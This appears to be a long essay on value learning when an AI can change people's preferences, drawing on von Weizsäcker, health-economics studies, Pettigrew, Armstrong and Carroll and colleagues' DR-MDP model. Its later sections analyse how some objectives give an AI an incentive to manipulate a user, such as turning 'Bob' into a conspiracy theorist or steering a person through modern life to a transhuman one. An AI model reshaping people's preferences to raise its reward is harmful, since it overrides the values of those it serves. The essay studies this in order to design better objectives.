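### What von Weizsäcker's result leaves open

An AI that chooses between a few very different environments can't rely on this result. Von Weizsäcker gives a counterexample with only three options, which is the circle in the third table above. The ancestral and modern selves both prefer modern to ancestral life. The modern and transhuman selves both prefer transhuman to modern life. The transhuman and ancestral selves both prefer ancestral to transhuman life. So the preferences are adaptive and the person is glad of every move, but they keep cycling through the three environments forever.

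The theorem excludes such circles by assuming that baskets vary smoothly, so that the person can take intermediate steps and always knows what "more of everything" would be. Environments may not meet these conditions. There may be nothing halfway between having a biological body and not having one, and modern life has more medicine than ancestral life but less quiet. Von Weizsäcker says that his proof doesn't simply carry over even to goods that come in whole numbers. An AI's designers therefore have to check the whole route for circles, even if the person endorses each move afterwards.

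The result also depends on what changes a person's preferences. The 2013 model covers only the influence of a person's own past consumption, and the 2005 paper sketches an extension to the influence of other people. An AI that argues with someone, or chooses what they read, could change their preferences in ways that neither model describes. And if people's long-run choices depend on where they began, von Weizsäcker thinks they may well get stuck at a basket that is better than any nearby basket but not the best overall.

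Getting from "reachable by improvements" to "better" requires a further assumption. Von Weizsäcker uses what he calls the Improvement Axiom, which holds that people prefer an improving sequence to staying where they are, even though they know it will change their preferences. He considers this a weak assumption and offers it in place of a full set of meta-preferences. The economist Christoph Vanberg, in *Adaptive Preferences, Normative Individualism, and Individual Liberty*, objects that the axiom introduces a new kind of preference, over whole sequences, and that it is not very plausible for alcohol or tobacco. Each cigarette may be an improvement by the smoker's current preferences, but many people would refuse the whole sequence if offered it in advance.

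Vanberg also points out that V could be used to justify coercion. The person used to (4, 1) refuses a direct switch to (2, 5), but V ranks (2, 5) higher. A planner who takes V to be the person's true ranking may therefore impose the switch at once, as when a parent forces a child to play the piano. Von Weizsäcker's theorem supports only the weaker conclusion that the person would accept a particular series of steps. Those steps count as improvements because the person consents to each one, and an AI that skips them doesn't have that consent.

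Whether people's preferences are adaptive is an empirical question. Von Weizsäcker's main evidence is habit formation: people who consumed more of something in the past tend to want more of it now. But people also get tired of things, and someone who has eaten meat for several days may want fish. Von Weizsäcker handles this by measuring consumption over periods long enough to include the whole cycle, which would also deal with many people who alternate between apples and oranges. *Adaptive Preferences and Institutional Stability* (von Weizsäcker, 2014) makes the more ambitious argument that institutions could not be stable if preferences were not adaptive. Vanberg replies that this ignores other theories of behaviour under which people would also be fairly predictable. But he accepts that adaptive preferences describe an important feature of human psychology, since most people seem to value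 what they have chosen before.

### How patients and the public value illness

The best-studied cases of people judging the same life from different standpoints come from medicine. If a sick person and a healthy one value an illness differently, there are three possible explanations. Being sick or healthy may shape their preferences, as living in a particular environment would. One of them may be wrong about what the illness is like. Or they may agree about the illness but use the rating scale differently, which would change the numbers but not their order.

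Health economists often measure values by time trade-off. They ask, for example, how many years in full health would be as good as ten years with an illness. Someone who answers "seven" gives the illness a value of 0.7, where full health is 1 and death is 0. *Patient and general population values for luminal and perianal fistulising Crohn’s disease* used this method with about 200 people who had Crohn's disease, a chronic inflammation of the gut, and 221 members of the public. Both groups valued the same four descriptions, two of which included fistulas, abnormal channels that the disease opens near the anus:

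| Described state | Patients | Public |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mild | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| Mild, with fistulas | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Severe | 0.73 | 0.65 |
| Severe, with fistulas | 0.69 | 0.59 |

The two groups put the states in the same order. They agreed closely about the mild states, but patients gave the severe ones significantly higher values. Either group's ranking is enough for an AI choosing only between these environments, but not for one choosing between risky options. Suppose an operation for severe disease has a 70% chance of restoring full health and a 30% chance of killing the patient. If we treat the values as utilities, the operation has an expected utility of 0.70. That is lower than the average value patients gave to living with the disease, but higher than the public's average.

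It is less clear why the groups differ. For the severe state without fistulas, 30% of patients but only 10% of the public would not give up any time for full health. Some patients may have learned that the disease is easier to live with than it sounds, in which case the public is mistaken. Others may have come to value their remaining years more, which would be a real change in preference, but about length of life rather than Crohn's disease. Some of the gap may also have nothing to do with being ill, because the two groups consist of different people.

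Rating scales add another problem. Lacey, Fagerlin and colleagues (2006), in *It must be awful for them*, asked 159 lung patients and 196 healthy people to rate life with lung disease from 0 (as bad as death) to 100 (perfect health). Some people rated a single description, either of someone who gets short of breath only after extreme exertion or of someone who is short of breath even at rest. Others rated five descriptions covering the whole range of severity.

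| Group | Gap between mild and severe, one description | Gap between mild and severe, five descriptions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Healthy people | 16 points | 45 points |
| Patients | 29 points | 67 points |

Seeing the other descriptions more than doubled the gap in both groups, although nobody's health had changed, so people were using the scale differently. They don't seem to have just been spreading their answers out, because healthy people who read all five descriptions but rated only one gave similar ratings. Apparently they needed to know how bad lung disease can get before they could say what a middling number meant.

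The gap between patients and healthy people is harder to classify. Lacey and colleagues explain it with prospect theory, in which people judge an outcome by its distance from their current state, and each further step away matters less. For a typical patient, mild disease is a gain and severe disease a loss. For a healthy person both are losses, and the step from mild to severe matters less than the step from healthy to mild. If this is right, a person's standpoint affects how they value these lives, though both groups still prefer mild disease to severe.

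People who have lived in both environments may not settle which is better, because their answers can depend on which one they live in now. *Misremembering colostomies?* (Smith, Sherriff and colleagues, 2006) studied patients who had had a colostomy, an operation that redirects the bowel through an opening in the abdomen so that it empties into a bag. The study surveyed 195 patients by mail, 100 of whom had since had the operation reversed and recovered normal bowel function, and 567 members of the public online. In a time trade-off, former patients valued life with a colostomy much lower than current patients did, and about as low as people who had never had one. *Systematic review of health state utility values for economic evaluation of colorectal cancer* lists a gap of 0.20 between former and current patients, which may come from the same survey.

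People who once had a colostomy don't seem to share current patients' view of it. Smith and colleagues suggest that former patients didn't recall their experience accurately and instead relied on a theory of what a colostomy must have done to their lives. But former patients may remember the colostomy accurately and care more about not having one now that their bowel is healthy. The groups may also have differed from the start, because people who expect a reversal may never adapt as fully as people whose colostomy is permanent. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to follow the same patients before, during and after a colostomy, and compare what they remember with what they said at the time.

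Until someone does this, the colostomy study is a warning against having an AI let people try the transhuman environment, bring them back, and treat their judgment as the informed one. Their judgment might simply reflect the environment they came back to.

### Moving house and choosing while hungry

Purchases avoid the problem of rating scales. Bart Bronnenberg, Jean-Pierre Dubé and Matthew Gentzkow, in *The Evolution of Brand Preferences* (2012), combined the grocery purchases of about 38,000 American households with records of where their members had lived. The leading brand of a product often differs between states, so they could compare migrants with lifelong residents who faced the same shelves, prices and advertising. When people moved, their purchases immediately shifted about 60% of the way from their old state's buying habits to their new state's. Half of the remaining gap was still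 there after 20 years.

Suppose a coffee brand has 60% of purchases in the state a person leaves and 20% in the state they move to. On these figures, new arrivals buy it about 36% of the time, and more than two decades later they still buy it 28% of the time. The immediate drop is little evidence about preferences, because prices and availability changed at the same time. The remaining gap between 28% and the local 20% is good evidence that past environments shape present preferences. Some newcomers may never have tried the local brand, but that is a weak explanation after 20 years of buying groceries there.

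The study concerns preferences among outcomes within an environment, not rankings of environments, so it can't be used to determine which of the three patterns people follow. But it does affect when to ask them. In the class-room model, preferences adjust to a new basket in one period, and the AI in the three tables waits until the person has settled in. If settling in takes decades even for coffee, an answer given a year after a move still partly reflects the old standpoint.

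Hunger, at the other extreme, comes and goes within hours. In *Predicting Hunger* (1998), Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen had office workers choose a snack to receive a week later. Some chose in the late afternoon, when they were likely to be hungry, and others just after lunch. For a snack that would arrive in the late afternoon, 78% of the hungry group chose something unhealthy, compared with 42% of the group that had just eaten. Hunger today has no bearing on hunger a week later, so the groups should have chosen alike. People expect their future tastes to be closer to their present ones than they will be, which economists call projection bias.

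This is the clearest case of a mistaken forecast among these studies, but it doesn't show which group chose better. When the snacks arrived and the workers could change their minds, many more took unhealthy snacks than had ordered them. The people who had just eaten when they ordered may have underestimated how hungry they would be, or they may have known they would be tempted and wanted to eat an apple anyway. In the second case, an AI that "corrected" their forecast would override their preference.

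The ancestral self's refusal of the transhuman environment could be projection bias on a much larger scale, because someone who has never felt artificial bliss may imagine it with their present tastes. With snacks, an AI can check for this bias by asking the same people before and after lunch. But nobody has moved to the transhuman environment, so the only available forecasts come from people who haven't experienced it.

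### Whose valuation health economists use

Health services have to decide which treatments to fund before these questions are resolved. Many of them count quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), which multiply each year of life by the value of the person's state of health. For the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, which advises the health service in England, patients describe their own health on a questionnaire and a sample of the public values those descriptions. Sweden's agency for pricing medicines prefers values from people who are in that state of health themselves.

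The usual argument for using the public's values is that the public pays for the care and may need it one day. The argument for using patients' values is that patients know what the illness is like. However, using patients' values doesn't always favour patients. On the figures for severe Crohn's disease without fistulas, a cure that lasts ten years is worth 10 × (1 − 0.73) = 2.7 QALYs by the patients' values and 3.5 by the public's. The better people adapt to an illness, the less a cure appears to be worth. A treatment that extends life by ten years without curing the disease is worth more by the patients' values (7.3 QALYs) than by the public's (6.5).

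## Choosing whose ranking counts when the rankings disagree

Like the health agencies, an AI that can move people between environments needs to know whose valuation to use. Suppose a person lives in the ancestral environment, and the AI can either leave them there or move them permanently to the modern or the transhuman one. Each row of the table shows how one of the person's possible selves would score the three environments. Assume the scores are already on a common scale.

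| Judged from | Ancestral environment | Modern environment | Transhuman environment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ancestral | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| Modern | 1 | 6 | 9 |
| Transhuman | 0 | 5 | 10 |

The AI could follow the present self, the self who would live in the chosen environment, or a weighted sum of all the selves' preferences. It could also follow a better-informed version of the person, the person's own preferences about which preferences to have, or a bargain the selves might strike. Or it could require all the selves to agree to a move, much as Bernheim and Rangel's rule requires agreement across all conditions of choice. That would leave the person where they are, because the ancestral self objects to both moves.

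### The present self and the future resident

If the present self decides, the person stays, because the ancestral self rates its own environment 8 and the others at most 4. The main argument for this rule is that only the present self exists when the AI acts, so only it can agree or refuse.

People also seem entitled to protect their present values from later change. Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, retells Derek Parfit's example of a young Russian count who will inherit large estates and wants to give them to the peasants who farm them. The count expects to lose his socialist ideals with age, so he signs a document that will transfer the land, and his wife promises not to void it even if he later asks her to. Years later he does ask, and Parfit thinks she should refuse because, in an ethically important sense, the older man is not the person she made the promise to.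 But this reasoning also weakens the present self's authority. Parfit (1973), in *Later selves and moral principles*, treats personal identity as a matter of degree, so a later self with only weak ties to an earlier one is also less bound by the earlier one's commitments.

Pettigrew objects that if the current self always decides, people can never give up their current values unless doing so serves those same values. When he suggested that his brother might learn to like broccoli, his brother joked that he didn't want to, because he would then eat it, and he hated it. The reasoning in the joke is mistaken because his brother cares about enjoying his food, and he would enjoy the broccoli once he liked it. The ancestral self may be making the same mistake about bliss wafers, or it may care about something other than pleasure. Letting the current self decide also makes the result depend on where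 the person started, since the modern self would have asked to move to the transhuman environment.

The opposite rule scores each environment as the person would while living in it. This gives scores of 8, 6 and 10, so the AI moves the person to the transhuman environment. Bykvist defends the idea behind this rule in *Can unstable preferences provide a stable standard of well-being?* He thinks how good a life is for you depends on your attitude to it while you live it, not on your opinion of it from inside some other life. On this view, the ancestral self's score of 0 is no evidence against the transhuman life.

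The rule depends on how strongly residents favour their own lives, not on which life they would rank first. Suppose a man would prefer being married whether or not he marries, but would hate his life if married and love it if single. The single life seems better for him despite his preference. *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* argues that we risk incoherence if we let preferences determine what is better for someone while desires determine what is good for them. In this example, the man's preferences would make a life he would hate better for him than one he would love.

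People often reason that they should do something because they will be glad they did it. Pettigrew tests this reasoning with the case of Deborah, who wants a child but has a virus. If she conceives now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around forty. Waiting three months would avoid this risk. If she didn't wait, she would come to love her child so much that she would be glad she hadn't, but this is a poor reason not to wait. In the table, the person will be glad they moved to the transhuman environment if they move (10 against 0), but they will also be glad they stayed if they stay (8 against 0).

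A more serious objection is that bad conditions may have produced the residents' approval. Suppose someone's society scores 2 by their present values. They could work to improve it to 4, or they could learn to approve of it as it is and would then give it 10. If only the future resident's score counts, they should learn to approve. This holds even if their past, present and future selves count equally, because the average is then (2 + 2 + 10)/3, or about 4.7, compared with 4 for improving the society. Pettigrew finds this intolerable when the society is oppressive. One could give no weight to a self who approves of oppression, but he points out that this would leave milder cases in which we would accuse someone of selling out.

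*Sour Grapes* (1983), by the political theorist Jon Elster, made famous a related worry that people adjust their preferences, without noticing, to what they can get. The title comes from the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. Elster calls these preferences "adaptive", a term that has a different meaning in von Weizsäcker's theorem, and contrasts them with preferences that people deliberately train themselves to have. Later writers, including Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, apply the idea to people who have been poor or oppressed for so long that they no longer want much.

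An AI could therefore discount a resident's score if it came from a lack of alternatives. But this doesn't clearly count against the transhuman self, because the ancestral self has never had an alternative either, and its 0 for a life it couldn't reach may be sour grapes. Applying Elster's idea requires examining how each self acquired its preferences, which the scores don't show.

### Weighting the selves

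A compromise is to multiply each self's score by a weight and add up the results:

V(e) = w_A · v_A(e) + w_M · v_M(e) + w_T · v_T(e)

Here v_A(e) is the ancestral self's score for environment e, w_A is the weight on the ancestral self, and likewise for the modern and transhuman selves. The weights add up to 1. Small changes in them are enough to produce any of the three outcomes:

| Weights on the ancestral, modern and transhuman selves | Ancestral environment | Modern environment | Transhuman environment | Choice |
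| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 3 | 5 | 6.33 | Transhuman |
| 0.55, 0.225, 0.225 | 4.625 | 4.675 | 4.275 | Modern |
| 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | 5 | 4.6 | 3.8 | Ancestral |

If the other two selves split the remaining weight equally, the modern environment wins only when the present self's weight is between 1/2 and 5/9.

Pettigrew's argument for weighted averages is geometrical. Each self's scores are the coordinates of a point, and the three selves' points form a triangle. The weighted averages are exactly the points in this triangle. For any other combination of the scores, some point in the triangle is closer to all three selves, so the combination departs further than necessary from what every self wants. The argument relies on ordinary straight-line distance, which Pettigrew derives from five conditions on how to measure disagreement.

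The argument doesn't determine which point in the triangle to choose. Burri (2022), in *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves*, objects that this gives people little guidance. In one of Pettigrew's examples, Fernando can bind himself now to giving a tenth of his pension to charity, but he knows that when he retires he will prefer to spend it on portraits of himself and his pets. Whether he should bind himself depends entirely on the weights, and rationality requires only that they add up to 1.

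Pettigrew suggests that it is reasonable to give more weight to selves whose values are closer to one's current ones, which favours Fernando's charity. Burri replies with the case of Fernanda, who wants the portraits now but will later want to give to charity. By the same reasoning, Fernanda should bind herself to the portraits. Burri thinks it is at least reasonable to give Fernanda's later self more weight because its values are morally better, and notes that Pettigrew's theory could accommodate this.

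Another problem with the AI weighting environments by closeness is that the weights, too, depend on the standpoint, so they can't settle a disagreement between standpoints. In the table, the ancestral self is about 11.6 away from the modern self and 12.8 from the transhuman self, while those two are only 1.7 apart. An ancestral person would therefore give little weight to either of the others. A transhuman person would give the modern self nearly as much weight as their own and the ancestral self very little.

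Pettigrew's own rule also differs from the table of weights because, for each possible outcome, it averages only the selves who exist in that outcome. In his main example, Aneri is choosing between becoming a conservation officer and joining the police. He scores the conservation job at 6, and it wouldn't change her values. He scores the police job at 2 by her present values but 18 by the values she would acquire. If f is the weight on her future self, the police job is worth 2(1 − f) + 18f, which is more than 6 when f is more than 1/4.

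The same calculation for the ancestral person gives a very different result from the equal weights in the table. If they stay, every self who exists is ancestral, so staying is worth 8. A move to the transhuman environment is worth 10f, because the present self gives it 0 and the future self gives it 10. A move to the modern environment is worth 4(1 − f) + 6f, which is never more than 6. If the present and future selves count equally, each move is worth 5 and the person stays. They move to the transhuman environment only if f is more than 0.8. This could happen if every year of life gets the same weight. With one ancestral year and nine transhuman years, for example, f is 0.9 and the move is worth 9.

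### What Harsanyi's and Arrow's theorems imply for selves

In 1955, Harsanyi proved a theorem that seems to support weighted sums without any geometry. Suppose each member of a group has preferences over lotteries that satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, and so does the group. Suppose also that the group is indifferent between two lotteries whenever all its members are. Then the group's utility function is a weighted sum of its members' utility functions. If the group also prefers one lottery to another whenever some member does and nobody prefers the reverse, all the weights can be positive.

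If we treat the three selves as the group, the theorem restricts what the AI may do. The ancestral self assigns a value of 4 both to the modern environment for certain and to a coin toss between the ancestral and transhuman environments. The transhuman self values both options at 5, while the modern self values the modern environment at 6 and the coin toss at 5. Since two selves are indifferent and one prefers the modern environment, the combined objective must score that environment above the average of the other two environments, so no positive weights can put it last. This is the only restriction that follows from these scores, and it still allows the AI to choose any of the three environments.

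The theorem also assumes that everyone agrees on the probabilities. Pettigrew gives an example in which two people disagree. Maura and Noni are deciding whether to stay at home, which is worth 0 to both, or see a film called *Washington*, which is either a biopic of the president or a political drama set in the city. Maura values the biopic at 3 and the drama at −5, and thinks there is a 75% chance that the film is the biopic. Noni's values and probabilities are the other way round. Each expects a utility of 1 from going, so both want to go. But whichever film it is, one of them will gain 3 and the other will lose 5, for an average of −1.

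A person's selves can also agree for incompatible reasons, because their beliefs change along with their values. Pettigrew therefore averages only the selves' utilities and takes the probabilities from the present self, whose beliefs should already reflect what it knows about the other selves' beliefs. He accepts that this sometimes overrides a preference all the selves share.

He also accepts that the answer can depend on how finely we describe the outcomes. If we describe the outcome only as "seeing *Washington*", Maura and Noni both give it 1, and the average favours going. He proposes describing outcomes in enough detail that no past, present or possible self would change its score on learning more, but nobody can yet describe a transhuman life in that much detail.

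Kenneth Arrow's theorem, from the early 1950s, is about rankings without scores. If there are at least three options, no method can turn every possible set of individual rankings into a group ranking while meeting three conditions:

- If every member prefers x to y, so does the group.
- No member's ranking always prevails.
- How the group ranks x and y depends only on how the members rank x and y.

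The selves in the table can still have a reasonable group ranking. Two of the three put the transhuman environment first and the ancestral one last, so majority voting gives a clear answer. But it gives no clear answer in the earlier example of a person who moves around three environments forever. There, two of the three selves favour each move, so the majority's preferences form a cycle.

Pettigrew keeps the condition against dictators but thinks the last condition is implausible for selves. The strength of a preference should matter, and an option's place in a ranking roughly indicates that strength, but scores are better evidence. If the ancestral self gave its own environment 30 instead of 8, all three rankings would stay the same, but the ancestral environment would now win under equal weights. So Arrow's theorem is a reason to measure how strong each self's preferences are, which requires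 a common scale.

Both theorems take the list of voters as given. Neither can determine whether a self who will never exist should be on it.

### Better-informed selves

The selves might disagree because some of them lack information. If the ancestral self gives the transhuman environment 0 only because the stranger making the offer is frightening, an explanation might raise that score above 8. The present self would then want to move. The best argument for following the judgement a person would reach if better informed is that it corrects mistakes without replacing anyone's values.

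The philosopher L. A. Paul raises a difficulty for this rule in *Transformative Experience* (2014). In her best-known example, you have the chance to become a vampire. Your friends who have become vampires all love it, but they say you can't understand what it is like until you become one. Paul distinguishes experiences that teach people something they couldn't have learned any other way from experiences that change what they value. Moving to the transhuman environment would probably do both. To inform the ancestral self fully, the AI would have to give it the experience, and the person who then made the judgement might no longer have ancestral values. Reports from people who have returned from another environment don't solve this, because former colostomy patients seem to judge life with a colostomy from the perspective of their present lives.

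Paul suggests that people can still choose rationally by asking whether they want to discover who they would become. This may help someone making their own choice, but an AI can't infer from a person's curiosity how much that person should risk to satisfy it.

The rule would work best if there were one correct set of values. Pettigrew considers the view that there is one true utility function, which each self's values estimate. The AI could then treat disagreeing selves like disagreeing witnesses and weigh their evidence. He rejects this view because it requires too many objective facts. Most people accept that the destruction of the world is worse than a scratched finger, but the view also requires a fact about exactly how much better self-direction is than conformity, or a life among books than a life in nature. Without such facts, the ancestral and transhuman selves could disagree even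 if both were perfectly informed, and the AI would have to decide which of them to inform.

### Meta-preferences and Armstrong's programme

People also have preferences about what to want. In Pettigrew's example, Giang values seriousness and sees no point in frivolity, but he would like to care about frivolity a little more, as his friend Gail does. He probably will if he spends more time with her. An AI that encouraged him to see her more would be changing him in a direction he has chosen, and it wouldn't need an outside standard for which values are better.

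Appealing to meta-preferences doesn't help if they change too. Someone who doesn't want children may be glad not to want them, and may later become a parent who is equally glad to want them. The AI could look for a preference about which meta-preferences to have, but that may also change, and few people have thought about it. It is also unclear why meta-preferences should have priority. Someone who watches talent shows and wishes they preferred Handel could change their taste in music, or they could decide that the wish is snobbery and drop it.

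Armstrong adds that many meta-preferences are conditional. People may want to adopt a philosophical position if someone gives them a very convincing argument, or to abandon a cause if pursuing it leads to disaster. Some want to keep a belief whatever the evidence, unless most of their friends give it up. The ancestral self might want to become transhuman only if people it trusts have done so first and are doing well.

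Meta-preferences are central to Armstrong's programme for building a utility function out of many small judgements, which he calls partial preferences. Someone who thinks "it would be worse if she believed that lie" is comparing two sets of possibilities within a simplified mental picture of the situation. Armstrong represents such a judgement as a number whose sign shows which set the person prefers and whose size shows how strongly, though he admits the size is hard to define. The AI must also work out which states of the real world the person's picture refers to.

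People make only a few such judgements at any moment, so the AI estimates what they would think if something like an email or a friend's question briefly brought a topic to mind. The topic can be new to the person, such as whether a newly discovered tribe of Neanderthals should have human rights. Armstrong keeps the prompts short and has the AI consider only the first one in a period of perhaps a week, so that the AI records the person's values without changing them much. He expects the answers to contradict each other, especially on new questions, but thinks the pattern of contradictions is informative.

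The AI then works through the partial preferences by level, starting with the most abstract meta-preferences and using the result at each level to adjust how it combines the judgements below. This produces a utility function over whole histories of the world. Suppose the ancestral person recoils from the transhuman environment but also thinks that fear of strangers shouldn't decide important questions. The AI would process the judgement about fear first and could then give the recoil less weight. So the programme gives priority to the present self, but can use that self's meta-preferences to correct its reactions.

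One reader worried that such a formal description could easily leave out a condition that matters, such as the day on which someone prefers apples to oranges.

Steiner prefers Armstrong's outline to most proposals for value learning, but he thinks it has too many hand-designed parts. In image recognition, researchers spent years building in features they understood, but large models with much more computing power eventually worked better. He compares Armstrong's outline to drawing the blueprint of a dam before learning how water and concrete behave.

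Steiner also suspects that most of the difficulty lies in steps that the outline takes for granted. To extract a partial preference, the AI must already understand people well enough to know what picture they had in mind. He also trusts an AI less the more meta-reasoning it does, because people often endorse principles about reasoning that would be disastrous in practice. He thinks Armstrong's scheme needs such principles because the AI never builds one explicit model of the person that could keep their separate answers consistent. This criticism seems right for the food example. An AI that always applied the sensible-sounding principle that fear shouldn't decide important questions would ignore people who were afraid for good reason.

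### A bargain between the selves

The AI could look for an agreement that all the selves would accept, instead of choosing among them. In a forum discussion about agents with unstable goals, one participant imagined Alice, who turns into a werewolf at every full moon. The human Alice could chain up the werewolf, and each could spend its time undoing what the other had done. Both would do better if they agreed on a compromise and stuck to it.

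John Nash proposed a rule for such cases in 1950. For each option, we multiply the parties' gains over what they would get without an agreement, then choose the option with the largest product. This rule has a big advantage over weighted sums because it doesn't need a common scale. If we triple all of one party's scores, every product triples and the choice stays the same.

Suppose that without an agreement each self would get its worst outcome, which is 0 for the ancestral and transhuman selves and 1 for the modern self. The modern environment then gives gains of 4, 5 and 5, with a product of 100. Each of the other environments gives at least one self no gain, so their products are 0. (Nash also allowed lotteries, and the best one here gives roughly a 75% chance of the modern environment and a 25% chance of the transhuman one.)

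But it is hard to see why the ancestral self should accept 0 as its fallback. If the selves fail to agree, the person stays where they are, and the ancestral self gets 8. The ancestral self has nothing to gain from either move, so the bargain leaves the person in place. Alice's two selves can bargain because they both exist and each can interfere with the other. The transhuman self exists only if the ancestral self agrees to the move, so it has nothing to bargain with. An AI could represent its interests anyway, but someone would then have to decide how much bargaining power to give it.

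### Whether this inconsistency is like any other

The 2021 commenter claimed that when the environment someone prefers depends on the one they are in, this is no more or less of a problem than any other inconsistency. This is right when all the selves will exist whatever the AI does. In Thomas Nagel's example, which Moreno discusses, someone favours an adventurous life when young and a quiet life when old. The person will grow old whichever life they lead, just as Fernando will retire whichever pension he chooses. The AI can treat these selves much as it would treat several people who disagree, using weights or some other rule, as it would need to in any conflict.

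Bykvist, in *Wellbeing and Changing Attitudes Across Time*, considers only changes of this kind, within a single life, and treats changes between possible lives separately. The ancestral person faces a change between possible lives, because the self who gives the transhuman environment 10 will exist only if the AI moves the person there. Before the AI can add up scores, someone must decide whether to count those of merely possible selves. With equal weights, the person moves if all three selves count, but stays if only the selves who exist in each outcome count.

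Picking up an orange could also be said to change the preferences by which the choice is judged, since the person then wants an apple, but the rest of their values stay the same. They can notice that they always want the other fruit, and decide to stop swapping or ask for both. After a permanent move to the transhuman environment, there may be nobody left who can judge the move from the ancestral perspective.

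The problem in the fruit case is also easy to notice, because the person complains after every swap. Pettigrew's example of Cheragh has the same pattern, but with a permanent choice. If she writes her novel, her literary standards will rise and she will wish she hadn't written it, but if she doesn't write it, she will wish she had. In the environment case, the person doesn't complain, because they approve of whichever outcome the AI chooses, whether it leaves them where they are or moves them to the transhuman environment.

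In a later paper on nudges, Pettigrew discusses a similar worry raised by Paul and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. A common test of whether a nudge is legitimate is whether the person approves of it afterwards, but if the nudge changed their values, they may approve only because of that change. An AI that used this test could justify almost any move, as long as the move changed the person's values so that they approved of it. Its designers therefore have to decide, before it moves anyone, whose judgement counts.

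## What an AI does with the combined objective when it controls the environment

Choosing whose judgement counts gets harder when the AI makes a series of choices, because each choice can change the person who judges the next one. Take the ancestral person again, with the same scores for the three environments. Suppose the AI can now move this person once a year and they adapt to each new environment within the year. The AI counts each year at the score given by the self who begins it. Over four years, three of its plans compare as follows:

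| Plan | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stay in the ancestral environment | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 32 |
| Move straight to the transhuman environment | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 30 |
| Spend a year in the modern environment, then move to the transhuman one | 4 | 9 | 10 | 10 | 33 |

The AI takes the indirect route, through modern life to transhuman life, because the ancestral self objects less to modern life than to transhuman life, and the modern self welcomes the second move. If the AI plans only three years ahead, it leaves the person where they are, because staying scores 24 and moving scores 23. By the ancestral self's scores, four years are worth 4 on the indirect route and 32 if the person stays. So whether the AI overrides the ancestral self, the only self it could have asked, depends on how far ahead it plans, which is unrelated to what the person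 wants.

### A model in which the AI can change the person

At the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2024, Carroll and colleagues presented a general model of such cases, the Dynamic Reward Markov decision process (DR-MDP). An ordinary Markov decision process (MDP) describes step-by-step decisions. It has a set of states S, a set of actions A, a rule T for how likely each action is to lead to each next state, and a reward function R that scores every step. A DR-MDP adds Θ, the set of cognitive states the person might be in, and gives each of them its own reward function:

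M = ⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩

At step t, the world is in state s_t, the person is in cognitive state θ_t, and the AI takes action a_t. The transition rule

T(s_{t+1}, θ_{t+1} | s_t, θ_t, a_t)

then gives the probability of each combination of next world and next person. R_θ(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) is the score the person would give this step if they were in cognitive state θ. Any θ can score any step, including steps the person lives through in a different cognitive state. The model can therefore record that someone would hate the thought of an AI manipulating them, even though they would be happy once it had. Each θ is a standpoint, and the combined objective is a function U(ξ), where ξ is a whole history of states, cognitive states and actions.

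Carroll and colleagues measure an AI's influence on a person by comparison with how the person's reward function would have developed if the AI had always done nothing. An objective creates an influence incentive if every best policy under it makes the reward function develop differently. The AI doesn't have to intend this. For example, an AI rewarded only for acting randomly has an influence incentive if random actions happen to change the person. But the definition requires an action that counts as doing nothing, which is hard to specify for a news feed that has to show something. In one example, Carroll and colleagues treat showing ordinary news as doing nothing and admit that this is somewhat arbitrary.

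The model also assumes that the designers know every reward function and how the AI's actions change the person. Carroll and colleagues suggest learning these from other people who are in the relevant cognitive states, which assumes that people in the same cognitive state score things alike. That might work for a website with millions of users, but not for transhumans, because none exist to learn from.

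*Constructive Alignment* later took this idea further by treating the problem as one of control, in which an AI's actions and the design of its interface both steer how a person's preferences develop. It also divides preferences into layers, from momentary wants through goals and identity to lasting values, so an AI could satisfy one layer while changing another. Tomašev and colleagues extend this from one person to a population in which each user has a personal assistant and users also influence each other.

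### Bob and the conspiracy theories

Carroll and colleagues' main example is Bob. At each step, an AI either shows him conspiracy theories or does nothing. Showing them turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist or keeps him one, and doing nothing returns him to his natural state, which is where he starts. The two Bobs score the AI's actions very differently:

| | Do nothing | Show conspiracy theories |
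| --- | --- | --- |
| Natural Bob | 10 | −100 |
| Influenced Bob | −100 | 100 |

Natural Bob wants the AI never to show him conspiracy theories, even if he became a conspiracy theorist, while influenced Bob wants it always to show them. No policy is best according to both, and Carroll and colleagues call such cases normatively ambiguous.

An AI that adds up scores needs to know which Bob supplies them. Four simple objectives have the form

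U(ξ) = Σ R_θ(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}), summed over the H steps that the AI plans for,

and differ only in which θ does the scoring. Over three steps, they give these totals:

| Objective | Who scores each step | AI never shows them | AI always shows them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Real-time | Bob as he is when the step begins | 30 | 100 |
| Initial | Bob as he was at the start | 30 | −300 |
| Final | Bob as he is at the end | 30 | 300 |
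| Privileged | One chosen Bob, here the influenced one | −300 | 300 |

Real-time scoring is the rule from the four-year example. A recommender system roughly follows it when it learns to maximise a user's clicks over a long period, because each click comes from the user as they are at that moment. In Bob's case, natural Bob gives the first conspiracy theory −100, and influenced Bob gives each later one 100. If the AI did nothing, natural Bob would give 10 at each step. Always showing him conspiracy theories totals 0 after two steps, compared with 20 for doing nothing, but 100 after three steps, compared with 30. An AI that plans two steps ahead therefore leaves Bob alone, while one that plans three or more steps ahead makes him a conspiracy theorist.

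Natural Bob could stop the AI by giving a much lower score than −100 to becoming a conspiracy theorist, and a defender of real-time scoring can reply that he should have done so if the change is so bad. But the score needed depends on how far ahead the AI plans. It must be below −800 to stop an AI that plans ten steps ahead, and below −8,900 for one that plans a hundred. If natural Bob may adjust his scores in this way, influenced Bob may raise his own in response, and the adjustments never end. The two Bobs would be voting strategically, and their scores would no longer measure how much each of them cares.

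Real-time scoring can also go against every self at once. Carroll and colleagues give an example with these scores:

| | Do nothing | Influence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original self | 5 | 0 |
| Influenced self | 25 | 20 |

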